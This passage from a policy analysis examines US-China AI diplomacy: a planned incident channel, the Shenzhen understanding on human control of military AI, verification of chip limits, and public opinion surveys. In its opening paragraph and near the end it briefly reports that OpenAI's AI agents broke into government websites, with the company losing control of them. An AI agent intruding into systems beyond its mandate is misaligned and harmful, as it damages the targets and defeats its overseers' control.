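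How much the two governments use the channel will depend on the definition. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. Those targets were outside China, so it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar case. Beijing might still want to know that an American company had lost control of its agents, since the next target could be Chinese.

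A channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum may make such refusals less likely, but it can't prevent them.

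The American and Chinese accounts of September agree on the channel and on a further dialogue in November, but differ in language and emphasis. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while Chinese statements and state media still called it artificial intelligence. China's account also includes a statement by Xi that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

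Veja reported on 19 November, eight weeks after the summit, that the two governments had still not settled how the channel would work. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, which the trade negotiators would again prepare. It isn't clear whether that session took place.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His wording varied during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human involved.

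The first of these rules might require a person to approve each strike, while the last could let a commander approve an operation and leave software to choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government hasn't said which it means.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account is even vaguer. According to Centrum.cz, the ministry said the two countries would prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it gave no specific limit on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so the omission this time is a reason to doubt that Beijing thinks it promised as much as Bessent described. Chinese officials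 may also think that "human control" already covers military use.

Even the clearest version would be very hard to verify, because a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program chose its target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision without really making any of them. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

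Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He could have meant anything from the understanding on military decisions to new rules for AI companies.

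### What Washington says it wants

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of aims on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

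If the two countries trusted each other's tests, exchanging test methods could eventually help them decide together when to lower a compute limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. But Bessent proposed sharing methods, which a government could do without revealing any results.

Trump's position changed between audiences. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

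These remarks are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but accepts direct deals with Xi. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made that distinction in September when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A chip agreement between the two countries would fit this position more easily than a treaty with its own inspectorate. However, it would probably need the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which would make it look more like the arrangements Kratsios rejects.

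The American belief in a decisive lead is a bigger obstacle, because it makes a limit much harder to sustain in the repeated game described earlier. Trump said at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins." Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A limit on training that slowed those laboratories would conflict with that aim, but an inventory of chips would not.

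The United States has considered checks on chip hardware, but only for chips it sells. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". It also called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

### What Beijing says it wants

Three days after the American plan appeared, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters there. The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. Its plan emphasises helping poorer countries to use AI, and supports risk assessments, safety tests and the sharing of information about threats.

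In the plan's passage on hardware, China urges countries to build data centres faster and develop unified standards for computing power. Such standards would mainly help different systems work together. A common unit for measuring Nvidia's and Huawei's chips would also be useful in an inventory, but the plan does not propose declaring chips, inspecting them or capping training.

Xi has since become more personally involved in AI. He attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and warned against "new historical injustices" in the AI era. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was making AI central to its geopolitical strategy. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Xi called for deeper cooperation on AI and the digital economy, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international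 cooperation on AI*. Xi's public statements on safety are not an offer to slow down, because a government can want AI under human control and still want to develop it as fast as possible.

Both governments say they want reciprocity. At the dinner where Bessent spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, described a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Bessent had also used the word. For chips, reciprocity could mean that both countries accept the same inspections, or that both are allowed the same amount of computing power. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so American negotiators could accept the first far more easily than the second.

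The leaders' unwritten understandings are already causing disputes. China's commerce ministry said the American chip rules issued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting violated what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell whether that is true. A hardware agreement would have to define its terms much more exactly, since a dispute over a missing cluster might depend on the meaning of one word.

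### What scientists from both countries have proposed

Scientists have discussed verification more directly than their governments have. Leading researchers from China, North America and Europe have met since October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Chinese signatories of the meetings' statements have included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who has advised the Chinese government on AI governance.

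Their proposals have become more relevant to hardware over time:

- In Beijing in March 2024, they called on each government to register AI models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability. They also named things AI systems should never do, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments and donors to fund research on verification that protects secrets. They hoped that states could one day check each other's declarations of large training runs, and listed security features on AI chips among the possible methods.
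- In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for international red lines specific enough to verify, and for national safety authorities to coordinate on them.

The Venice statement shows that prominent Chinese scientists are willing to support checks on chips in principle. It leaves hard questions open, such as who would make the devices, which data centres inspectors could enter and what would happen after a failed check. People who attend a dialogue on AI safety are also more likely than most of their colleagues to favour such measures.

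Chinese security officials took a different view of chip monitoring from the scientists in the dispute over the H20. The two positions are compatible, because the scientists proposed methods that both sides would trust and the officials objected to an American feature in chips sold to China. But Beijing would have to consult its security officials before letting any foreign device into a data centre, and they have so far treated monitoring mainly as a threat.

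Others who want the talks to succeed would start with developers instead of chips. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies, so neither would need access to the other's data centres. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but neither side could be sure that the other was enforcing it.

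### Surveys and forecasts

Opinion polls give some evidence of what the public in each country would support. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed Americans for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned another poll of Americans that year. In China, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence ran a small survey in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in both countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

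| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the think tank | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, September–October 2025 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe |
| Center for Long-term AI | 566 people in China, April 2023 | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months? | About 27% agreed |
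| Melbourne and KPMG | About 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024–January 2025 | Should international laws regulate AI? | 76% said yes |

None of the four surveys asked about AI chips, foreign inspectors or a treaty between the United States and China. An American who wants safety rules might still object to Chinese officials visiting a data centre in Virginia. The Chinese survey suggests that support depends heavily on what people are asked. More than 90% of its respondents wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models used in public services, over three times as many as supported the pause. Its sample was too small to represent China, and it predates most of the events described here.

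The comparison between the countries is also unreliable. The American polls were about general rules and a hypothetical technology, while the Chinese one was about immediately stopping work on a particular kind of model. Support for a pause might have been low in China because people thought it would keep Chinese companies behind OpenAI.

Surveys of experts, such as the one Aarne and Petrie used, have focused mainly on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of what Xi or Trump would sign.

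One well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, does include a hardware agreement. It is a detailed story about the near future with two endings. In the less disastrous one, the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only AI systems the treaty allows. The story shows what some forecasters think a deal would need, but they attached no probability to it. Advanced AI systems also help to negotiate the agreement and design its enforcement, so the story is limited evidence of what human officials could arrange with present technology.

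### How much to believe

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would accept, because a government that intended to cheat would also have reason to praise cooperation. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would keep to a limit on chips. Suppose also that Beijing would be 95% likely to call for human control of AI if it would keep to the limit, and 85% likely if it wouldn't. The call should then raise the official's estimate only from 50% to about 53%.

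An offer is much stronger evidence of a government's intentions if making it would harm a government that planned to cheat. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a government that would keep the limit had a 60% chance of opening a large data centre to foreign inspectors, and one that wouldn't had a 10% chance. If the government let inspectors in, the estimated chance that it would keep the limit would rise from 50% to about 86%. If it refused, the estimate would fall only to about 31% because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, an honest government may also refuse inspectors to protect its secrets. Chinese officials could make the same calculation about Washington.

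Governments can overstate or understate their terms. A leader returning from a summit has reason to exaggerate its results. The American account of Shenzhen came from officials defending a trip that, according to KJZZ, had mainly produced agreements to keep talking. The Chinese government also had domestic reasons to want calm relations, with a major Communist Party congress due in 2027.

Before serious negotiations, both sides would gain by sounding less willing to make a deal than they are. If Beijing said it would accept inspections in return for Blackwell chips, Washington would start bargaining from that proposal and might offer less. If Washington admitted that it feared losing control of its own AI systems, Beijing could ask for more. Both governments may therefore be more open to a deal than their public refusals suggest, and private talks would be a better way to find out.

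Officials can also be wrong. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites that year. If he believed it, he would see less reason to accept limits on American developers. An incident channel could correct such mistakes if each government used it to report its own companies' failures.
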